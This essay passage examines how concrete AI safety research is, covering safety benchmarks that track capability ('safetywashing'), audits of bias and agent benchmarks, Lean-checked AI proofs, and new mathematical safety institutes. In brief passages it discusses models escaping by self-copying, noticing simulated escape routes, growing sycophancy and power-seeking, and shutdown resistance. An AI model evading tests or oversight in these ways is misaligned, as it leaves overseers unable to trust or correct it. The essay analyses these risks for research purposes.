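The description fits other parts of AI safety less well. Lee Sharkey, who studies the internal mechanisms of networks, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that his field inherited a paradigm from neuroscience. Its researchers assume that networks represent things and that many units can share one representation. They disable parts of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain. But Sharkey thinks this paradigm is not very good. Researchers found that single units often respond to several unrelated things, adopted a method to separate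 them, and then found that the method splits some concepts and misses others. They still have no satisfactory definition of a "feature". Kuhn would call this a crisis, which happens to fields that already have a paradigm. Sharkey accepts that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

Other researchers think their colleagues have drawn the wrong lesson from the label. Because the field lacks shared concepts, they spend a lot of time explaining their own, in the hope that everyone will eventually converge. But Franklin gave the study of electricity its paradigm by explaining a device that already puzzled the other schools. An AI safety researcher who follows his example would find out which problems the rival camps consider important, and solve one of them. This reading is more faithful to Kuhn, and it makes the label a poor excuse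 for vagueness, since researchers can make claims that turn out to be wrong even if their field lacks agreed standards.

AI safety may never have a single paradigm. Kuhn noted that medicine, technology and law form professions differently from the sciences, because they exist to meet a need in society. AI safety also exists to meet such a need, and doctors manage with several bodies of theory at once.

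### Metrics and microcosms

Hendrycks and Woodside proposed to make safety research concrete by organising it the way machine learning researchers organise their work. The first step in a new problem is to define a good metric, preferably one a computer can calculate. People's judgements are slow, expensive and inconsistent, whereas an automatic score lets anyone compare two methods and notice small improvements, many of which can add up to a large one.

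The second step is to find what they call a microcosm, a simpler problem that resembles the large one closely enough to be informative. Someone designing a racing bicycle, for example, might start in a wind tunnel. The ImageNet photographs were a microcosm for deep learning because methods that did well on them usually did well on other visual tasks too. Some simplified problems leave out too much to be useful. Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of certain grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares.

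They also wanted work that many people could share and that would outlast current methods. New machine learning techniques regularly replace old ones, so a safety method from 2009 would probably be useless by now, but a good data set or a larger research community could have lasted.

Later in the same series, Hendrycks and his co-author applied this approach to a list of research areas, asking how much general progress in AI would help solve each problem and how much solving it would speed up general progress. They preferred work on honesty to work on truthfulness. Honesty requires a model to say only what it believes, while truthfulness also requires it to be right and therefore rewards general knowledge. They predicted that an aversion to power would probably weaken as models improved, because seeking power would become a more effective strategy.

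### What the history of computer vision supports

Hendrycks and Woodside's main evidence for this approach was the history of computer vision, in which deep learning overtook researchers who had spent years on geometry, probability and optimisation. They say that researchers "don't get to choose their favorite paradigm", and compare the earlier researchers to someone who sets out to build a mail-delivery robot and begins with differential geometry.

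This is good evidence that a problem can look mathematical and still be solved by other means, but weaker evidence that the mathematics failed. By their own timeline, the geometric analysis was largely complete in the 1990s, and engineers still use it to reconstruct the shape of a scene from several photographs. The geometers answered their own questions well, but their work did not help much with telling a cat from a dog.

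Computer vision researchers also had labelled photographs, so anyone could count the errors of a geometric method and a neural network and compare them. Safety researchers can count bad behaviour in a test, but they mostly want to know about situations that nobody has tested, including some where even one failure would be too serious to allow. If a method based on trial and error and a method based on theory both pass every available test, we cannot tell from the scores which to trust in those situations.

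Microcosms have the same weakness. Engineers have compared wind tunnel results with real bicycles and aircraft, so they know the tunnels are informative. Researchers could likewise check that success on ImageNet carried over to other tasks. Nobody can yet compare a small simulated takeover with a real one, so choosing a microcosm depends on a theoretical argument about which features matter.

A reader of the 2022 essay also objected that deep learning replaced older methods because it produced more capable systems, whereas a safer system might have to be less capable. For example, a hospital that obeys privacy rules gives its model less data to learn from, but that doesn't mean the rules have failed. On this view, theory could always produce less capable systems than deep learning and still be worth using for safety. The point is fair, though a theory has to produce a usable system before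 anyone can trade capability for safety.

One case also cannot establish a general rule, and cryptography suggests the opposite, since it improved once researchers started from definitions and proofs. Computer vision is still the closer comparison for the network itself, although cryptography may be
 more relevant to the safeguards around it.

### Safetywashing

Hendrycks and his co-authors directly tested the proposal to rely on metrics in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. If a larger model automatically gets a better "safety" score, a company can present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

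They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put them in a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the direction $PC_1$ along which the models differed most, and each model's capability score was its position along that direction:

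$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. For $m$ models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If two rankings of four models differ only because the top two have changed places, the sum of squares is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

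| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman systems) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
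| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | Avoids seeking power in text adventures | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 0.815 in mathematics. The first four benchmarks are therefore at least as close to general capability as one capability test typically is to another. One of the four is ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped to create.

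More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so developers cannot expect that problem to disappear as models improve. The MACHIAVELLI result agrees with the 2022 prediction about power, although scores differed little between models.

A high correlation means that the score would probably have risen anyway, so the rise is poor evidence that safety research achieved anything. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety, since more capable systems may really cause fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too. With 26 models, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.2, so 0.8 is clearly high, but the true value behind a measured 0.33 might not be below 0.4, which Ren and colleagues treat as the limit for a low correlation.

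They concluded that intuitive arguments are a bad guide to which benchmarks are independent of capability, and recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. This partly undercuts the 2022 list of research areas, which relied on such arguments.

### What later audits found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same safety concept should have ranked models similarly, but they often agreed only weakly. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had warned about one version of this score, which BBQ's creators had included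 only to check reading comprehension.

Tests of AI agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether 571 records of agents at work are safe. Its main score, $F_1$, combines precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

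Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. That gives it a score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues then compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. The AgentHarm score does not distinguish between a model that refuses a harmful task and one that tries and fails, so some of Llama's apparent safety may be incompetence. Incompetence cannot be the whole explanation, because other weak models had poor safety scores.

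Their own first result shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, the two benchmarks appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 would have produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Few benchmark designers check for this. A review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that only 16 per cent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

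### Why a metric needs a concept

These failures support the most common reply to Hendrycks and Woodside, that researchers have to know what they are trying to measure before choosing a metric. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a science's concepts determine what counts as evidence and how people measure progress. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 38 per cent of about 210 safety benchmarks explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The others may still measure something useful, but a disagreement between two of them is hard to interpret.

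*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* illustrates the problem with a joke about entropy. An observer who lacks the concept notices that some quantity rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it must be a confused mixture of two things. A physicist who has the concept sees a single quantity, but more measurements alone would not have given the observer that concept.

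The safetywashing study contains a good example of theory supplying one. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and the outcome (1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. If one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the second model is right more often.

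The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that depends on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of the calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.2. Using the definition, they could identify the calibration error as the part to keep. The Brier score was developed for weather forecasting in 1950, so a good definition can survive changes of technique at least as well as a data set.

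The reply goes too far if it means all the theory must come first. People used thermometers for well over a century before physicists worked out what temperature was, and the readings helped them do it. A crude metric can expose a confused concept, as the audits of bias benchmarks have shown. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, a test of whether models decline harmful requests. It asks whether there is a single tendency to refuse that could explain a model's answers before asking how well the benchmark measures that tendency.

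### Four tests of concreteness

A benchmark can be precise and still measure the wrong thing, and a theorem can be correct and have no bearing on any real system. Neither a number nor a proof is enough to make research concrete. Four questions are more useful:

1. Is there a defined quantity or object, so that two people who disagree about everything else would calculate the same answer?
2. Does the work predict something that could turn out to be false?
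3. Have the researchers said what result would make them give up?
4. Can other people take on part of the work without first adopting the researchers' whole way of thinking?

Researchers neglect the third most often. Christiano has said that ARC might discover within a year that its approach has failed. Such a statement is unusual, and it is useful even to people who expect ARC to fail.

R-Judge does well on the first question because its score has an exact formula. It does very well on the fourth because five independent researchers could download it, run it and find its weakness. But the formula defines a score, not safety, and the score alone predicts nothing about how a model will behave as an agent. To get a prediction, someone would have to add a claim that could prove false, such as "models that score higher will complete fewer harmful tasks". Benchmarks also rarely come with a condition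 for abandoning them. Designers could easily supply one, such as a promise to withdraw the benchmark if a program that ignores its input beats real models.

One question in agent foundations is whether a single utility function can make an agent accept shutdown without trying to prevent it or cause it. This question is well defined within the three-step model of 2015. Anyone can propose a function and anyone else can look for a counterexample, so the question does well on the first and fourth tests. A proposed solution can fail, and several did. But the question doesn't include a prediction about any trained network. Nobody stated a stopping point in advance, although the 2025 proof that no single reward meets all five criteria across a broad class of problems now provides a natural one. "What is an agent?" is much less concrete and does badly on every test. Work on it can still be worthwhile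 if it leads to something more definite, as the vague question of how to reason about unproved mathematics led to the exact condition for logical induction. But researchers working on it should be able to say what a more definite question might look like.

The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a recent example. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. It had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In February 2026 the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round, but the institute has since written in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other subjects,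 so the fund is not committed to a single paradigm. *Our priority research areas* divides the fund's research questions by discipline so that an economist, for example, could find a problem without first learning the whole field.

One grant went to the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of training more predictable. Ordinary training finds good networks, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which treats training like the motion of an object that loses no energy to friction. They designed it so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution.

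That distribution is a defined quantity that researchers can test by training many networks. If the solutions do not follow it, the theory is wrong about networks of that kind. The project will also test whether changing the attention blocks of transformers makes training faster, which other groups could check even if they have no interest in alignment.

The link to safety is less concrete. Silverstein and Ganguli want to know whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. To test this they need a way to recognise an aligned solution, and a probability distribution over weights does not provide one. They could start with a substitute they can define, such as a classifier that relies on the animal instead of the sofa, and test whether their method makes that solution more likely.

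The institute's public description of the grant does not specify what result would lead the researchers to abandon the method. One such result could be that the trained networks depart from the predicted distribution by more than a set amount.

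## Should theory come first now that AI proves theorems?

The UK fund pays for theory and experiments side by side. Some safety researchers go further and argue that people need a theory of very capable AI before anyone builds it. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, runs a track for foundational work because the hardest problems "may not be solvable with experiments alone". Spelled out in full, the argument for theory first has five premises:

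1. Very capable systems will face conditions that no test has covered.
2. Regularities that people found by testing need not hold in those conditions.
3. With the right theory, people could work out which regularities will hold.
4. People can find such a theory in time.
5. The theory will apply to the systems that companies actually build.

### Where tests stop being informative

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that safety testing will eventually fall short. They argue that engineers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to overpower them, but its behaviour matters most once it is strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can go and repair.

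OpenAI expects a more gradual change. It has defended releasing its systems step by step, arguing that people learn from each one before a slightly stronger one arrives. If the steps are small, no new system is very different from the last one people tested. This is a good answer for most kinds of failure, but not for a system that has behaved well only because it lacked the means to misbehave. A model that cannot copy itself to another computer will pass every test of whether it escapes, but those results are no evidence of how the first version that can copy itself will behave. Engineers could simulate an escape route, but a capable model might notice the simulation.

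No regularity is guaranteed to hold in new conditions, so the dispute is about how often regularities fail. Belkin is optimistic. In a passage that Imbue quotes, he attributes deep learning's success to fundamental patterns in data, which he compares to gravity, rather than to luck. Hendrycks and Woodside trusted the steady improvement of larger models more than any theory. The scaling laws support this optimism, but they describe averages, which rare dangerous behaviour barely changes.

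The two-weight network from earlier shows what a theory could add. If its weights start close to 2.37 and 1.27, whose product is about 3, they settle at that solution when trained at learning rates of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 or 0.13. At 0.15 they leave it, because the stability boundary at $2/\eta$ puts the limit for this solution at a learning rate of about 0.139. Someone who had recorded only the final weights from the first four runs would expect 0.15 to work too.

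Most theories don't come with such a clear limit. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the motions of the planets very accurately, but Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicts. Astronomers discovered this by measurement, because no one could tell from Newton's equations where they stop being accurate. Hendrycks's view that safety needs continuing effort partly reflects this problem, since new circumstances can undermine a theory's assumptions as well as a test's results.

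The best reply is that people can examine a theory's assumptions before they rely on it. RESI accepts that testing is crucial for finding failures, but adds that tests cannot show that important classes of problems are absent. Belkin agrees at least that tests are not enough. Though optimistic about regularities, he finds it hard to see how anyone could control such complicated systems without fundamentally understanding them.

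### Time and relevance

Few people argue that humans can find a theory in time. Simon and colleagues note that major sciences usually take decades to develop, and Christiano gives ARC only about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, the most prominent believers in the need for a theory, think nobody will find one soon enough, so they want governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans rather than count on more theory research to make AI safe. The main hope for finding a theory in time is that AI systems will do the research much faster than people could.

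Hendrycks doubts that a theory would apply to the systems companies build, because researchers don't choose which technique wins. One reply is that companies could restrict themselves to systems the theory covers, but this would be expensive if less restricted systems were more capable. Another is to begin with today's networks, as learning mechanics does, and accept that a new technique might make the theory obsolete. A theorem that holds for every architecture avoids that risk. The hallucination theorem is one, but it only establishes a limit on one kind of error, which is far from a general account of safe behaviour. There seems to be a trade-off, since a theory that survives changes of technique will usually explain less about any particular system.

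If the five premises are independent, someone who gives the first three a 90 per cent chance each and the last two 30 per cent each would give all five together about 7 per cent. A 7 per cent chance could easily justify funding theory, because the stakes are so high. It would be a poor reason to stop other safety research, or to assume that a theory will be ready when companies need it.

### Steam engines and cryptography

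People on both sides appeal to history. The mathematician Boris Hanin has compared neural networks to steam engines, which people built long before they understood them. In an article that JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, carried, he said that "we know almost nothing about how neural networks actually work". Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his theory of engines in 1824, and by the early 1850s physicists had an exact limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work:

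$$\text{efficiency} \le 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

With a boiler at 150 °C (423 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), no engine of any design can turn more than 28 per cent of the heat it takes in into work. No number of tests could have established that limit for every design. But people had used engines profitably for more than a century without knowing it, and Carnot had real engines to learn from.

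Carnot's theory also doesn't predict when a boiler will burst. Engineers learned about that largely from accidents, including one that killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, and turned the lessons into rules about materials and pressure. This worked because plenty of engineers were still alive after every explosion to study it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people would get the same chance with a powerful AI, so the history of steam cannot settle their dispute with OpenAI. But it suggests that theorists could explain very well how a machine performs without knowing how it fails.

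An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) gives examples in which mathematics came first, including public-key cryptography and modern control theory. Early control theory, however, followed engineering practice. James Watt fitted governors to his engines in 1788 to keep their speed steady, and James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of governors 80 years later.

Public-key cryptography is a better example. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a code that locks messages with a public key, which anyone may know, and unlocks them with a secret one, but nobody had yet published a complete code of this kind. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised one, called RSA, the next year. Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secrecy came only in 1982, and plain RSA does not meet it because it always encrypts a given message in the same way. An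 attacker who knows that the message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both with the public key and see which result matches the encrypted message. Mixing random data into each message prevents this.

The definition therefore came after the first system but early enough to improve it. RESI expects definitions and constructions to develop together in a similar way in AI safety. That is a more realistic lesson from cryptography than completing all the theory before anyone builds anything.

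Cryptographers' guarantees also depend on assumptions. In *AISN #87*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a US government statement on 2 December 2026 that discoveries by AI companies affected the security of some cryptographic systems in use. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had discovered flaws in some of the encryption used online. A security proof usually assumes that a mathematical problem is hard. If someone finds a fast way to solve that problem, the proof is still valid but the system is no longer secure.

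### What AI can prove

AI systems have recently become very good at one part of theory, proving theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models. One of the papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. A few days later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

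Many such proofs come with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to interpreting these checks, gives several examples. Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an ordinary computer ran out of memory trying to check them. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest arguments in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers over a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

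AI systems that prove theorems should help with questions that researchers have already stated exactly. If they had existed in 2015, they could probably have determined within days whether a proposed utility function for the shutdown button met all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria. But Soares and colleagues assumed a satisfactory definition of "shutting down", which no proof could supply. Nor could a proof within their three-step model show that a trained network behaves as if it had a utility function.

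### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even in pure mathematics, choosing the statement is a separate job from proving it. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Xena shows how easily someone could write it in Lean as

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n\ge 3:\quad a^n+b^n\ne c^n$$

Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but would reject any attempted proof.

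A mismatch is more dangerous when the formal statement is true but weaker than the intended one. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. The code for Lech's conjecture, for example, covers only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the code passed the check could easily think the main result had been verified. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still have to check that the formal statements match the originals.

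Some formal statements are so long that checking them is hard. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's guide says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and the proof impossible.

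That reassurance does not carry over to safety, because mathematicians already knew what the classification should contain, whereas there is no agreed list of everything that counts as harm. If a definition of harm leaves out some harmful actions, "this system causes no harm" becomes easier to prove. At the extreme, someone might accidentally write conditions that no input can satisfy, which would make any claim about all such inputs true. An AI system could then prove the claim in one line, and a computer would correctly accept the proof. A successful proof is therefore weak evidence that the definition of safety is good, and a very easy proof may be a warning sign.

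### Solving and understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object that companies have turned solving problems into a benchmark when it is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people could hardly do it without finding new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas until students could learn them. The medallists fear that a flood of quick solutions will end this process.

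In *Resolutions*, a note from December 2026, Bhatt and Kollár describe a case of proof without understanding. They released 4.5 million lines of Lean that an anonymous person had sent them, containing a proof of a major result in algebraic geometry. Their computer took several days to check the code. While it ran, a language model wrote explanations of some of the results, which the two mathematicians had only glanced at.

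In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with the medallists. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says standards of understanding have always changed. He argues that no individual could fully absorb even the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and that mathematicians as a community can interpret what an AI produces.

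Nguyen's position is strong enough for some safety purposes. If people understand a specification and a computer has checked a proof that a controller meets it, nobody needs to find the proof illuminating. Understanding matters more when someone has to choose the specification or decide whether a theorem about last year's networks still applies after a change in training. The medallists' distinction matters in these cases, because a researcher with a long list of true theorems still has to work out which one is relevant.

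Some evidence suggests that AI is weaker at this open-ended part of research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models in November 2026 on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

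Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They asked AI agents to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

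Neither experiment asked a model to choose mathematical definitions, so this evidence is indirect. It may also become outdated quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a best average score of 65 per cent on Epoch's work tasks in October, and a newer model reached 82 per cent in November. It would be unwise to rely on a safety plan that assumes AI will remain bad at choosing concepts.

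### Could automated theory outpace experiment?

Theory has long been at a disadvantage to experiment, and some researchers expect AI to reverse this. An experiment on a very large model takes a lot of computing time, and for the most dangerous behaviour it may be unsafe. A proof checker can check an argument reliably with little computation, so an AI system can try thousands of arguments and discard the ones that fail. Questions like ARC's, about how to estimate a network's output, also suit automation, because a computer can score every proposed method against sampling.

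The safety startup Resolution has applied this approach to singular learning theory. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how the startup's AI agents wrote a Lean proof of resolution of singularities, a theorem that the theory relies on and that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. A researcher and some agents first prepared a 112-page plan divided into small steps, and another agent then managed the work. It took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code.

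A simple case shows why the theorem matters for learning. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is $x^2+y^2$. Substituting $x=u$ and $y=uv$ turns it into

$$u^2(1+v^2)$$

The bracket is never close to zero, so the loss is small only when $u$ is small. A small patch $du\,dv$ in the new coordinates corresponds to an area of $|u|\,du\,dv$ in the old ones. Up to a constant factor, the area in which the loss is below $\epsilon$ is therefore

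$$\int_0^{\sqrt{\epsilon}} u\,du = \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

The exponent of $\epsilon$ is 1, which is the learning coefficient of the disc described earlier. A disc doesn't require this substitution, but the loss surface of a network can cross itself or come to a sharp point. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable substitutions exist in those cases too, as long as the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point.

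Resolution says it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and it hopes to use the results to shape how models learn. This is real help from AI with a theory that safety researchers care about, though the central theorem was already 62 years old. Fitting the theory to real networks is harder. A ReLU unit has a corner at zero, so networks that use ReLUs need a separate argument. The theory is also Bayesian, while real networks are trained by gradient descent, and the gap between the two remains.

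Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the project as a sign that the boom in mathematics may help make AI safe. He is right that a startup can now do mathematics that would once have taken specialists years. But AI is also speeding up the development of the systems that the theory has to cover. In the same newsletter, Clark reports a test in which models rebuild existing software from a compiled program and its documentation. Every model scored zero when the test came out in May 2026, and by October the best one completely rebuilt 18.5 per cent of the programs. If theory and capabilities both accelerate, it is unclear whether theorists gain any time.

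Speed can also do harm. Avigad and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. In safety theory, for instance, researchers could correctly prove hundreds of theorems that rest on a careless definition of an agent. Automated theory could therefore make researchers much more likely to prove the theorems in time, but do less to ensure that the theorems apply to the systems companies build.

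### Mathematicians move into safety

More mathematicians are now working on that connection. In November and December 2025, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week Focus Period, "Mathematical Science of AI Safety", to study what neural networks do and how they learn. The Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI, in Toronto, offers two-year fellowships in mathematics for AI safety. Their topics include theories of very wide networks, ways of tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and renormalisation, a method from physics for ignoring small-scale detail.

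The most prominent recruit is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. He then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and in September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) as its scientific director. According to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026), MAISI has an initial US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that supported MIRI a decade earlier under the name Open Philanthropy. MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester at a time to learn from and work with developers of the most advanced models.

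MAISI's first full research semester starts in January 2027. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes a programme much like a university department's, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Newcomers will start by learning the existing theories. When speed matters, MAISI will skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman says he would be "thrilled to be scooped" if someone else solved safe superintelligence before the institute opened.

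In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, an opinion piece for TIME from 30 November, Tsimerman (2026) argues that mathematics is critical to a rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations. His main question is how to work out from the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network what it has learned, how it represents the world and how it makes decisions. MAISI also wants precise, reusable methods for quantifying AI's risks.

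This plan differs usefully from early agent foundations because it starts with trained networks and puts mathematicians next to the people who build them. Tsimerman says mathematicians are comfortable working where nobody yet has the right ideas, and the right ideas are a large part of what safety theory lacks. The danger is that talented newcomers will choose problems for their mathematical appeal, as Hendrycks and Woodside thought some computer vision researchers had done. The question "What has this network learned?" is also still too vague to prove a theorem about. A good early result for MAISI would be a narrower version of that question, with a definition that engineers could test against a real model and possibly find wrong.
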